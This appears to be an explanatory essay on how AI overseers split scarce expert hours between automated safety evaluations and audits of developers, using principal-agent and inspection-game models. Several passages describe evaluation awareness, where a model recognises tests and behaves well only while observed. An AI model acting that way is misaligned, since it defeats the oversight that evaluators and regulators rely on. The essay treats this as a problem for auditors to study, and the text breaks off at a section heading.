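# Dividing expert effort between automated evaluations and audits of AI developers

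## Automated evaluations, expert audits and the shortage of auditors

AI developers test their most capable models before release, and government institutes, non-profit evaluators and sometimes consulting firms increasingly check that work. These outside groups can run automated tests on a model, which take almost no human time once written, or send experts to examine the model together with the company's records, safeguards and staff. These experts are scarce, so whoever oversees a developer has to decide how to use their time.

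Suppose a developer's new model has passed all its automated safety tests, and an independent auditor must decide whether to spend 400 expert hours on it, about two weeks' work for a team of five. The pass is a reason to send the team elsewhere. But the model could have passed because the tests were too weak or because it recognised them as tests, and the company's riskiest system might be one that nobody had tested.

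### What each method can observe

The literature uses "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries, uses "audit" to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures a model or the organisation behind it. Sorting the work by how much human time it takes is more useful for dividing expert hours. An automated evaluation is a test of a model that software runs and scores, so one more run takes little human time. In an expert audit, skilled people with access to non-public information examine a developer's models, records, safeguards or staff.

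An automated evaluation typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and records its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, in hacking or biology for example, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Both kinds rely on the behaviour that the test elicits, so if the prompts fail to draw out a capability, the result looks the same as if the model lacked it.

Such tests take very little human time. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a simulator that puts a chat agent through 108 scenarios in 12 minutes for $0.17; one human evaluator, at 15 minutes a scenario, would need 27 hours and cost $540. The human figures are estimates, and judging a chat agent is much easier than searching for dangerous capabilities, but automation clearly saves human time. Computing can still be expensive. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the average price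 of running SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, stayed roughly constant while the bill for some individual models rose to thousands of dollars. A bigger computing budget can cover such bills, but it does not increase the supply of experts.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the harm would occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much one result can change a belief under a fixed testing budget, and checked eight evaluation suites against that limit. They were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose, for example, that a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. A model that misbehaved once in every hundred trials would do this by luck about four times in 100,000. One that misbehaved once in a million would do it 999 times in 1,000, so the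 auditor would have learned almost nothing about failures that rare.

Another problem is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently from how it otherwise would. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe themselves unobserved. Running more tests does not help if the model can recognise all of them. Evaluators still see some value in their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He also said that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings in which evaluators obtained them.

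An expert audit draws on evidence that model outputs don't contain. Brundage and colleagues' list includes incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. Auditors may also get versions of the model with the safeguards removed. They can use this material to determine whether the company followed its own release procedure, or whether it published only its favourable test results.

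They can also catch what the same proposal calls abstraction errors, where someone examines one part of a company correctly and mistakes it for the whole. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool has much broader permissions. A company may relax a filter after the test, so the system its customers use is no longer the one that passed. It may protect its public interface well but its stored model weights badly, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without the safeguards. In the invented case, a 400-hour audit might uncover any of these problems, but rerunning tests the model has already passed would not.

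Audits have their own weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by depth on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, they still assume that the records they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Audit conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks because companies constantly change their systems. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. For a common harm that software can score reliably, Kaur's result favours the benchmark over an audit, and having an expert repeat the work by hand wastes the expert's time.

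### Why expert hours are short

An auditor of a leading developer needs to understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and for some risks biology or weapons as well. Many of the people who know the subject best hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, so they propose barring lead auditors from holding direct equity and requiring everyone else to disclose it. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. They call the figure a rough first approximation, but today's evaluator organisations are far smaller.

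Short evaluation periods limit audits separately from the shortage of auditors. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but received four and cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR, which reported the case, also quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, who says that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A larger staff helps less if the developer gives evaluators only four days of access. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, would ease that limit but tie scarce people to one company.

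### Four uses of an expert hour

Some expert time has to go into building and checking the automated evaluations. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which presents a curated collection of tasks for testing AI agents, drew on 14 experienced reviewers. After a first screening, a panel of three chose 100 tasks. At least two senior reviewers then re-examined each one, checking what models had done and whether the scoring software had judged it correctly, which adds up to at least 200 senior reviews. A sound test can be reused on every later model, but it loses value if developers train on the test material. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view or keep the material without the auditor's consent.

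Experts can also read the results that software flags. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) covers a version of this problem in which an AI system makes decisions one after another and a confidence score determines which ones an expert reviews. The aim is to use the expert as rarely as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit. How well this works depends on the score. In the invented case, this use would take none of the 400 hours, because the model passed everything and nothing was flagged.

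Scheduled and random audits take place whether or not a flag has been raised. For governance and security practices, which change slowly, Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year. Random selection is the only one of the four uses that gives a fair estimate of what the flags miss, because a team that reads only flagged cases never learns what the unflagged ones contain. Some of this time may go to back-checks, in which a second, independent auditor repeats a sample of audits to test the first auditor. An auditor short of staff will be tempted to drop back-checks because they look like duplicated effort.

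Experts are also needed to investigate incidents. Incidents happen in actual use, so the evidence they provide doesn't depend on artificial test settings, and a near miss can warn of a worse failure to come. However, incidents are unpredictable and reveal a problem only after something has gone wrong. An auditor whose hours are all committed in advance has no time to investigate a serious incident, so it makes sense to keep some hours in reserve. The investigators' findings can then inform new automated tests.

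### Hidden care and the order of events

Economists study this sort of oversight as a principal-agent relation. The principal is the regulator, auditor or board that oversees the developer. Contract theory calls the developer the agent, but "developer" is the safer word because "AI agent" now means a piece of software.

The main problem in this relation is moral hazard. The principal cannot directly observe how much care the developer takes, only signals that partly depend on that care. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) gives the example of vehicle insurance. A fully insured driver may become careless, and the insurer sees the accident but not the driving, so it makes the driver bear part of the loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this hidden action from adverse selection, which concerns hidden facts about a party before the relation begins.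 For an AI developer, care might mean honestly trying to break its own safeguards, or postponing a release when a result is doubtful. Such care takes time and money that a developer can save by being careless.

A signal is anything the principal can observe whose odds depend on how careful the developer is. The more strongly the odds depend on care, the more informative the signal. The measure used in economic models is Fisher information, which is large when a small change in care greatly changes the odds of each result. A test that measures a model's abilities precisely is still uninformative in this sense if careful and careless developers pass it equally often.

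Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, set out a sequence that carries over to AI with little change:

1. The developer takes care or does not.
2. The automated result arrives, at no extra cost to the principal.
3. The principal decides whether to pay for an audit, which yields a second signal.
4. A sanction or an approval follows, based on both signals if there was an audit and otherwise on the automated result alone.

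In the original model, the last step is a wage, and the principal announces beforehand how likely an audit is after each possible result. Monitoring intensity is that probability or, more loosely, the amount of expert auditing, either across all cases or among cases with a particular result. Under a lower-tailed policy, audits follow a bad first signal, and under an upper-tailed policy, they follow a good one. The auditor with 400 hours and a model that passed is considering an upper-tailed audit. In the formal models, either policy can be best, depending on the overseen party's attitude to risk.

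The prior announcement matters because, by the third step, the developer has already been careful or careless, and an audit cannot change that. If the threat of an audit worked, the experts will probably find nothing, and the 400 hours will look wasted. A principal who reasons this way will skip the audit, and a developer who foresees this has less reason to take care. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit policy, even when an audit no longer looks worth the experts' time. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies benefit systems where software flags applicants for human audit. There too, the principal commits first, and the applicants decide whether to misport knowing the policy. Real auditors may not be able to bind themselves like this, especially if the companies they audit also choose and pay them.

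### Two meanings of a better signal

People who expect better signals to reduce the need for auditors are usually thinking of automated evaluations. Suppose that new tests in the invented case pick out careless developers much more reliably. A pass is then stronger evidence of care, so an audit adds less and the auditor can reasonably move hours to another company. In a worked example, Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné also find that a more informative first signal leads to fewer audits.

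Audits can also improve, for example if auditors gain access to training records and staff while the tests stay the same. A pass on the tests is then worth as much as before, but each expert hour reveals more. An audit that was too weak to be worthwhile may now be worth doing, so monitoring intensity rises. Further improvement can lower it again. A careless developer has the same 20% chance of being caught whether there is a 20% chance of an audit that always detects carelessness or a 40% chance of one that detects it half the time, so a principal with very good audits can use fewer of them. The formula in the same worked example gives this rise and fall.

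Some tools are hard to classify as improvements to tests or to audits. Software that summarises a developer's internal logs for the experts may make an audit more revealing, and may also reduce the expert effort it takes, which in the same model raises the frequency of audits. A regulator planning to cut expert staff because AI has reportedly improved oversight would first need to find out whether it improved the tests or the audits.

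## Models of when to audit: after good results or after bad ones

An auditor with time for ten audits a year could send its experts to the developers with the worst automated results or, at the same cost, to those with the best. Economists have studied this choice for more than forty years, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how the party being overseen feels about risk.

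These models go back to management accounting and to Baiman and Demski's *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (1980). In management accounting, a "variance" is the gap between a budgeted cost and the actual one. A manager can't investigate every variance. If the only aim is to find and fix faults, the manager should investigate whenever a fault is likely enough to justify the expense. In a companion article, Baiman and Demski (1980) asked what changes when the costs depend on an employee whose effort nobody can see. They found that investigating selected variances helps motivate the employee, but that the best policy is "far more subtle" than when motivation isn't at stake.

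Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) note in *Optimal Monitoring Design* that the principal in their model already knows how much effort the contract terms it sets will induce. The audit matters only because pay depends on its findings.

### How an audit after one result changes the incentive

In Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's working paper, the source of the sequence set out earlier, X is the free automated result, K is the cost of an audit and Y is the audit's result. The principal looks for the cheapest combination of payments and audit probabilities that the developer (an employee in most of this literature) will accept and that gives it an incentive to take the intended level of care.

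Each result has a score, also called the likelihood ratio, which is the proportional change in the result's probability when the developer takes slightly more care. A positive score is evidence of care and a negative one is evidence of carelessness. Scores average zero, and their variance is the Fisher information, written I_X for the automated result and I_Y for the audit. If the two results are independent given the level of care, their scores add up, and the best payment rises with the total.

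Suppose that each result scores +1 or −1 with equal odds, and that the principal can audit half the time. If it audits after good automated results, the developer's total score is 2, 0 or −1. If it audits after bad ones, the total is 1, 0 or −2. Both policies have an average score of zero and a variance of 1.5, so they provide equal information by the Fisher measure. However, the developer can get a very bad total if audits follow bad results, and a very good one if they follow good results.

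Older methods of ranking information systems compared only how widely the scores spread, so they could not rank these two policies. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné developed a finer ranking in *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* (2007), the journal article that followed the working paper. Economists had long known that stronger incentives expose the overseen party to more risk, for which it wants compensation. The article adds that a principal who audits only after certain results must also balance incentives against downside risk, the risk of especially bad outcomes.

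### Why most early results favoured auditing bad results

Baiman and Demski had identified a range of situations in which the best policy is to audit only after good results or only after bad ones, depending on the case. Later work tended to favour auditing after bad results. In *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, Dye (1986) allowed the principal to audit at random, but showed that in a variety of contexts the principal does better to investigate every time output falls below a critical level and never otherwise.

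In Dye's model an audit either happens or doesn't. Kim and Suh (1992), in *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, let the principal choose how much to spend on each audit. They assumed diminishing returns to this spending and found that it falls as the observed outcome improves, in a variety of contexts. An auditor following this policy would spend the most hours on the developer with the worst result and fewer on one with a merely poor result, rather than reserving all its hours for developers below a cut-off.

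Random audits help a regulator estimate what the automated tests miss, but Dye's result implies that in these models the regulator gains nothing by making audits unpredictable. Telling the developer in advance which automated results will trigger an audit gives all the incentive needed, as long as the developer can't manipulate those results.

In Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's approach, whether it is right to audit more after bad results than after good ones depends on two features of the developer's attitude to money.

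### Where an extra risk costs least

Economists describe that attitude with a utility function u(w), which gives the satisfaction from a payment w. Its slope u′ is the satisfaction from one more unit of money. For a risk-averse party, the slope falls as the payment rises, so the party values a gamble at less than its average payout. Absolute risk aversion, R = −u″/u′, measures how strongly the party dislikes a small gamble at a given payment level.

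*Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter, 2016) defines a prudent decision-maker as one who prefers extra volatility to go with good outcomes. Suppose someone will have one good year and one bad year and must face a coin toss for €1,000 in one of them. A prudent person would rather have the toss in the good year, when a loss hurts less. The paper describes the usual measure, absolute prudence, P = −u‴/u″, as the propensity to prepare for an inevitable risk.

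An audit adds an unavoidable risk to the developer's payment, because the auditors may find good or bad things. If the difference in the developer's satisfaction between a good and a bad audit result is fixed, the audit gives the developer the same extra reason to take care whichever automated result it follows, since the odds of the audit result depend only on care. The principal has to compensate the developer for the risk, and the compensation can differ between good and bad automated results, so the principal should audit after whichever result requires less compensation.

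The table compares three hypothetical developers with different utility functions. Each developer's satisfaction is 2 after a bad automated result and 5 after a good one, and a coin toss then raises or lowers it by 1. The table shows how much more money the principal pays on average with the toss than it would pay to give the developer the same average satisfaction for certain.

| Utility of a payment w | Extra cost after a bad result | Extra cost after a good result | Cheaper place for an audit |
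|---|---|---|---|
| w^(2/3), mildly risk-averse | 0.27 | 0.17 | after good results |
| w^(1/2) | 1 | 1 | no difference |
| w^(1/3), more risk-averse | 6 | 15 | after bad results |

In the last row, a certain satisfaction of 2 costs the principal 8 units of money. A coin toss between 1 and 3 costs 1 or 27, an average of 14, which is 6 more than the certain payment. At the higher level, the certain payment costs 125 and the coin toss costs 64 or 216, an average of 140, which is 15 more.

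Under the general condition, audits belong after good results if absolute prudence (P) is more than three times absolute risk aversion (R), and after bad results if it is less than that. If P = 3R, only the frequency of audits matters.

The number three comes from the cost of a small gamble in satisfaction, which is roughly proportional to R multiplied by the square of the money at stake. As the developer's payment rises, two things change:

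- Each unit of satisfaction takes more money to provide, because extra money matters less to a richer party. The amount at stake grows at the proportional rate R, so its square grows at 2R.
- Risk aversion itself changes, at the proportional rate R − P. If the developer is prudent enough, it falls.

Adding the two rates gives 3R − P. When this is negative, the gamble gets cheaper as payments rise, and the principal should audit good results. Auditing good results is therefore best only if prudence is strong enough to outweigh the larger sums needed to change a well-paid party's satisfaction.

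Under constant relative risk aversion, a common family of utility functions, the condition depends only on a coefficient γ. A party with this kind of utility feels the same about gambling a given share of its wealth whether it is rich or poor, and γ measures how strongly it dislikes such gambles. Marginal utility is u′ = w^(−γ), and differentiating twice more gives R = γ/w and P = (γ + 1)/w. So P exceeds 3R when γ + 1 > 3γ, or γ < 1/2. Audits should therefore follow good results when γ is below 1/2 and bad results when it is above 1/2.

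Many of the standard utility functions in economics imply auditing bad results. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and under constant absolute risk aversion P equals R, so it can't reach 3R. This helps to explain why Dye and Kim and Suh found policies aimed at bad results in so many settings. Auditing good results is optimal only when the developer is mildly risk-averse.

A similar but separate condition determines the shape of pay. *Prudence and the Convexity of Compensation Contracts* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2017) shows that rewards should accelerate as the evidence of care improves if prudence exceeds twice risk aversion, which in the same family means γ below 1. For a developer with γ between 1/2 and 1, the principal should offer accelerating rewards for good results but still audit the bad ones, so large rewards for good results don't imply that the auditor should check those results.

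The condition also determines whether the developer would welcome an audit. With logarithmic utility, the best contract pays an audited developer the same on average as an unaudited one with the same automated result. But the audited payment varies, so a risk-averse developer would rather not be audited. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné call the audit a stick in this case. When P exceeds 3R, the developer is better off with an audit, and the audit becomes a carrot. In the invented case of the model that passed everything, the developer would hardly see 400 hours of examination as a reward unless it led to something valuable, such as quicker approval or wider release.

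### How often to audit

With square-root utility (γ = 1/2) it makes no difference which results trigger an audit, so the frequency of audits can be worked out on its own. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné use this case as their example. For care to be worthwhile, payments must respond to the total score, and the less information the score contains, the more strongly they must respond. Strong responses mean large risks, for which the principal pays. Apart from a fixed amount that covers the developer's effort and its alternatives, the principal's expected cost is

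1/(I_X + M·I_Y) + K·M,

where M is the share of cases that it audits. The left-hand term is the cost of the risk and falls as audits add information. The right-hand term is the cost of the audits. One more audit is worthwhile until the saving equals its price, which happens when I_X + M·I_Y reaches √(I_Y/K). Solving for M gives

M = (√(I_Y/K) − I_X)/I_Y,

with M set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number and to 1 if it gives more than 1.

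| Information from the automated result, I_X | Information from an audit, I_Y | Cost of an audit, K | Share of cases audited, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |

In the top three rows, the target for total information is √4 = 2. The automated result provides I_X of this, and audits provide the rest. When I_X rises from 1 to 1.5, the amount left for audits halves, and so does the number of audits. When I_X reaches 2, the principal stops auditing.

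The formula also quantifies how auditing rises and then falls as audits improve. With I_X and K both at 1, the principal does not audit until I_Y exceeds 1. The frequency of audits then rises to a peak of one case in four at I_Y = 4 and falls slowly after that.

The principal also audits less often when an audit's cost, K, is higher. With I_X = 1 and I_Y = 4, it audits every case if K is 0.16 or less and none if K is 4 or more. If K measures expert hours at a fixed price, and software for reading a developer's logs halves it from 1 to 0.5, the share of cases audited rises from 0.25 to about 0.46. Total expert time falls only slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.23, because each audit takes half as long. Halving K from 2 to 1 would instead raise total expert time from about 0.21 to 0.25. Such software may therefore mostly give a regulator more audits from the same staff rather than free up staff.

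The effect of the price of audits holds outside the square-root example. At the low price, the policy that is best when audits are cheap must cost no more than the policy that is best when they are expensive, and the reverse must be true at the high price. Together, these two facts imply that a higher price can't lead to more frequent audits. This argument doesn't depend on the developer's attitude to risk or the form of the sanction. The effect of a better automated result has no such general proof. It depends on the square-root formula and on the assumption that the automated result and the audit measure care separately.

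A regulator also can't use the formula to set a staffing level without first estimating I_X by comparing careful and careless developers on the same test.

### When the automated result and the audit share errors

For AI models, the assumption that automated tests and expert audits are independent measurements often fails. Experts may begin by reading the transcripts of the automated tests. A model may also recognise both the software's scenarios and the experts' probing as tests, and behave well in both. The two results then share an error, so their scores can't simply be added as if they were independent evidence.

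In the extreme case, an audit that reruns the automated tests adds no information, however informative those tests are, but the formula would count their information twice. Evidence from a different source, such as decision logs or staff interviews, is less likely to share the tests' errors. This is a reason to direct experts to the company's records when the model has already been through many tests.

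A link between the audit's result and the automated one can also make the audit more useful, because the audit can reveal an error in the automated result. For example, auditors may find that the test questions had leaked into the training data. The leak may be weak evidence about how careful the company is in general, but it explains the high score, so the principal can discount that score.

Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné report that Lambert's *Variance Investigation in Agency Settings* (1985) showed that correlated signals can make a two-tailed policy best, in which the principal investigates unusually good and unusually bad results but not those in between. This is a sensible precaution for an automated evaluation, since an extreme score in either direction may come from a fault in the test.

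The same policy can arise from the developer's preferences. Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, covers cases where the result of comparing prudence with risk aversion depends on the level of payment. A developer might be very cautious about outcomes that threaten its survival and nearly indifferent to risk among profitable ones. The condition would then favour auditing bad results at the bottom of the range and good results at the top. *Disappointment Aversion, Corporate Standards, and Variance Analysis*, a 2023 conference paper, derives a two-tailed policy from employees' disappointment when they fall short of the company's standard, which they treat as a reference point. The best policy in its model is to investigate performance far outside the expected range in either direction.

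So the case for auditing only after good results, or only after bad ones, is fragile. It assumes separate errors and a stable attitude to risk, and a regulator can't be sure of either. The more general lesson, that audits should depend on the automated result, holds even if both assumptions fail.

### A company in place of an employee

The condition on prudence describes a person who dislikes risk, but an AI developer is a company whose investors can spread their money over many companies. If the developer cares only about average profit, it is risk-neutral, and there is no reason to audit it in these models. The principal could attach very large rewards and penalties to the automated result alone, and the developer would not ask for compensation for the risk.

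Audits can still be worthwhile if the automated result measures the wrong thing. Budde (2007), in *Variance analysis and linear contracts in agencies with distorted performance measures*, studies a principal and an employee who are both risk-neutral. The value of the employee's effort varies with circumstances. The employee is paid on a performance measure and knows, before choosing how hard to work, how strongly the measure will respond to effort. In one example, the response equals the true value of effort plus a constant h. As h grows, effort increasingly earns credit unrelated to its value, even though the measure looks ideal because it is perfectly correlated with the true value. The principal then has to weaken the reward to avoid paying for too much effort. Budde's general formula implies that the joint gain falls from 1/6 when h is zero towards 1/8 when h is very large. The gain would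 also be 1/8 if the employee knew nothing about the circumstances.

An investigation that records effort solves the problem in this example. The principal can subtract the credit that any effort would have earned and reward only the part that varies with the true value, which restores the full gain. A safety benchmark could be distorted in a similar way if work on it raised the score whether or not the danger it covers was serious for that model. Experts who saw how the developer had spent its time could correct for this. Making the benchmark more precise would not help, because the distortion does not come from noise.

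Budde's contract uses the investigation every time, so it provides no rule for which results should trigger one. But it changes the reason for auditing, and therefore which improvements to automated evaluations matter. An improvement can replace audits if it brings the test closer to what the regulator cares about, but one that only reduces random error does little for a risk-neutral developer's incentives.

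The people who run a company may be risk-averse even when its investors are not, especially if they could lose their jobs over a failed audit. The conditions on prudence could then apply to them, provided that boards and managers pass the rewards and penalties on to them.

Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné also assume a risk-neutral principal, which may not describe a regulator. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter argue that a regulator taking a precautionary approach, as in food safety, is better described as prudent, and they include regulated firms among their examples of the overseen party. They find that the more the principal fears downside risk compared with the overseen party, the more rewards should level off for the best results. The difference between bad and mediocre results then matters more to the overseen party than the difference between good and excellent ones. Their model has no audits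 that depend on an earlier result. But if rewards hardly change among good results, more exact evidence about those results has little effect on incentives, which favours using experts after worse results.

All of these models treat an audit purely as a source of incentives, which is a further reason to be careful with them when the danger is serious. A regulator may also learn from an audit that an AI model is dangerous and stop its release. That benefit exists even if the audit does not affect how carefully the developer worked, and it can justify auditing an AI model that passed every test if the tests are known to be weak.

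### Fines and market access in place of wages

Regulators can fine developers, delay a release or refuse access to the market, but they do not pay developers wages. A fine fits the models fairly well because it is a payment that increases as the evidence gets worse. But the law or the company's ability to pay limits how large a fine can be.

A cap on fines lowers the value of auditing the very worst results. If a developer's automated results are so bad that it will owe the maximum fine whatever the experts find, an audit can't change the sanction, so it adds no incentive. Experts would do more good auditing results that are bad enough to raise doubts but not bad enough to guarantee the maximum fine. It still makes sense to audit after bad results, but with fewer hours spent on the very worst.

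When market access is all or nothing, the developer's prudence makes no difference, because there are no outcomes between approval and refusal. Suppose the regulator approves any model whose total score is above zero, and an audit moves the score up or down by one point. The regulator will then approve a model with an automated score of 3 and refuse one with −3, whatever the audit finds. An audit is worthwhile only if the automated score is within a point of zero. Conditional approvals, such as a release limited to certain customers, would restore some intermediate outcomes, so attitudes to risk would again matter somewhat.

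The model by Georgiadis and Szentes is related but has no free automated result. The principal buys evidence piece by piece at a constant cost and stops once the total is clearly good or clearly bad. The employee then gets a bonus or only the base wage. This policy is best if relative risk aversion is constant and above 1/2, the same threshold as before. If it is below 1/2, the principal can get as close as it likes to the result it would get by observing effort directly, by paying a very large bonus with a small probability.

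This means that giving a team of expert auditors a fixed number of hours is wasteful. The team should work only until its evidence is decisive. In the invented case, 400 hours would be the maximum, and 100 might be enough if the records quickly confirmed or contradicted the test results.

In a continuing relationship, the regulator can also threaten to withdraw access later. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) models a principal who chooses which signals to gather and how to respond to them. When the sanction is termination, the best monitoring looks for bad news. A regulator in that position would have its experts search for evidence of carelessness, such as ignored warnings or skipped tests, and would have less use for evidence of exceptional care. This result covers what experts should look for during an audit, but not whether a good or a bad automated result should prompt one.

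One argument for auditing good results is that it can encourage developers to do work that benchmarks miss. If rewards depend on benchmark scores, a developer will put its effort into tasks that are easy to measure and neglect others, such as protecting its model weights or listening to internal critics. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné cite a 1999 paper by Sinclair-Desgagné that proposes using high performance on the easily measured tasks to trigger audits of the others. If a favourable audit brings a reward, a high benchmark score is worth more to a developer whose other work would pass the audit, so it has a reason to do both well. This argument does not depend on prudence or the form of the sanction. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné add that their own analysis, which has only one kind of effort, would need extending to cover this case. The proposal also assumes that the developer earned its high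 score through real work, and a developer that can inflate its scores may lower them just enough to avoid the audit.

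## Models of cheating and of audits promised in advance

In Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's model, the developer chooses only how much care to take, and more care makes a good automated result more likely. A real developer can also get a good result by working only on what the tests cover, reporting a better score than it got, or breaking a rule in a way that the tests usually miss. An auditor who looks only at bad results will not find the problem in any of these cases.

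### Rewarding the test and neglecting the rest

Neglect of work that benchmarks don't measure is an example of what economists call the multitask problem, for which the standard reference is a 1991 article by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If measured and unmeasured work compete for the same staff, a bigger reward for test results makes the neglect worse. A smaller reward reduces the neglect, but then less of the measured work gets done.

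Sinclair-Desgagné's remedy is to audit the unmeasured task after good results on the measured one. An example with invented numbers shows how this can work when the unmeasured task is security. Work on the test costs the developer 10 and raises the chance of a good result from 0.4 to 0.8. Work on security also costs 10 and raises the chance that experts would approve of it from 0.3 to 0.9. The table compares a reward of 30 for a good test result with a reward of 35 paid only if the test result is good and the experts then approve of the developer's security.

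| What the developer works on | Net gain if a good test earns 30 | Net gain if a good test and a good audit earn 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 4.2 |
| The test only | 14 | −1.6 |
| Security only | 2 | 2.6 |
| Both | 4 | 5.2 |

When only the test counts, the developer does best to ignore security. Under the combined reward, it does best to work on both. This work costs 20 and gives it a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of earning 35, or 25.2 on average.

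Auditing security after bad test results instead would take only a quarter as many audits. But the developer could then collect the reward for good security only after doing badly on the test, so the principal would have to raise the reward for a good test to compensate. Using rewards alone, the principal would have to promise 100 for a good test and about 83 for a good audit after a bad one, for an average payout of 95.

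The argument reverses if an audit can only lead to a fine. Auditing after good results then penalises the developer for doing well, and the developer may prefer a mediocre score that avoids an audit. This policy therefore suits a regulator that can offer rewards.

### Results that the developer reports itself

Auditors often learn the result of an automated evaluation only from the developer. *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger, 2012) models an employee who alone sees the outcome of their work and reports it to their employer. The employer checks the report with an imperfect audit, which is more likely to catch bigger lies. An employee caught lying loses the reward but faces no further penalty.

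In a simple version, the reward equals the reported score, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point of exaggeration adds two percentage points to the chance of exposure. A developer with a true score of 10 does best to report 30. It is exposed and loses everything 40% of the time, but its average reward is 18 instead of 10. With a true score of 40, it would report 45 and gain only half a point on average. From 50 upwards, it tells the truth. As in Roger's model, developers with the worst results are the most tempted to exaggerate because they have the least to lose. Developers with high scores still need the threat of an audit to keep them honest. If the auditor stopped checking reports above 50, every developer would report a score above 50.

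Roger finds that stronger incentives require closer checking, whereas most models treat the two as substitutes. A steeper reward makes lying more attractive, so the audit has to be more accurate. Suppose the regulator in the example adds a flat 30 to every reward that survives the audit. Honesty then becomes the best choice from a true score of 20 upwards, because even a mediocre developer now has something to lose. However, the flat part gives developers no reason to improve their scores. A regulator that makes market access depend sharply on one benchmark therefore needs to check the reported results more thoroughly, or run the benchmark itself.

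### An inspection game

A regulator that runs the tests itself is still not protected against violations that the tests miss. The following game, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates this.

A developer can gain 90 by breaking a safety rule, but if anyone discovers the violation, the developer pays 100 and ends up 10 worse off. Automated evaluations catch a share s of violations and never flag a developer that complied. After a clean result, an auditor can send in experts, who find 90% of the violations the evaluations missed. An audit costs the auditor 1.8, and finding a violation is worth 20 to it.

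Start with the developer. If the auditor examines a share a of clean results, the chance of discovery is

s + (1 − s) × 0.9 × a.

The developer gains by breaking the rule whenever 100 times this chance is less than 90, so it is indifferent at a chance of 0.9. When s = 0.5, the condition is 0.5 + 0.45a = 0.9, which gives a = 0.89. When s = 0.8, it is 0.8 + 0.18a = 0.9, which gives a = 0.56.

The auditor cares about how likely a clean result is to hide a violation. An audit pays for itself if 20 × 0.9 times that likelihood is at least 1.8, so the likelihood has to be at least one in ten. If a share v of developers break the rule, the clean results consist of v(1 − s) violators and 1 − v compliant developers. Violators make up one in ten when 9v(1 − s) = 1 − v, or

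v = 1/(1 + 9(1 − s)).

This is 1/5.5 = 0.18 when s = 0.5 and 1/2.8 = 0.36 when s = 0.8.

An auditor that can't commit to a policy won't keep auditing every clean result, because nobody would then break the rule and the audits would be wasted. It won't stop auditing altogether either, since everyone would then break the rule and audits would be well worth doing. Expectations are stable only when each side expects the other to act at a rate that leaves it indifferent between its own options. At those rates the chance of discovery is 0.9, so a tenth of violations go undetected.

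| Share of violations that evaluations catch, s | Audit rate after a clean result | Audits per 100 developers | Violations per 100 | Undiscovered violations per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 81 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 40 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 0.89 | 0.10 | 6 | 50 | 5.0 |
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 halves the number of audits but doubles the number of undiscovered violations. A clean result from a better test is more reassuring, so violations have to become more common before the auditor thinks an audit is worthwhile. This continues until s reaches 0.9, where the evaluations alone make breaking the rule unprofitable and the problem disappears. A regulator that improves its tests and lets auditors follow their own judgement could see undiscovered violations rise for quite a while before they fall.

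The turning point depends on the stakes. If the developer gained 60 instead of 90, evaluations that caught 60% of violations would be enough. But s is the share of violations caught when developers know the tests and want to pass, and a test's success against accidental faults is weak evidence of how large s is.

### Bigger fines and keener auditors

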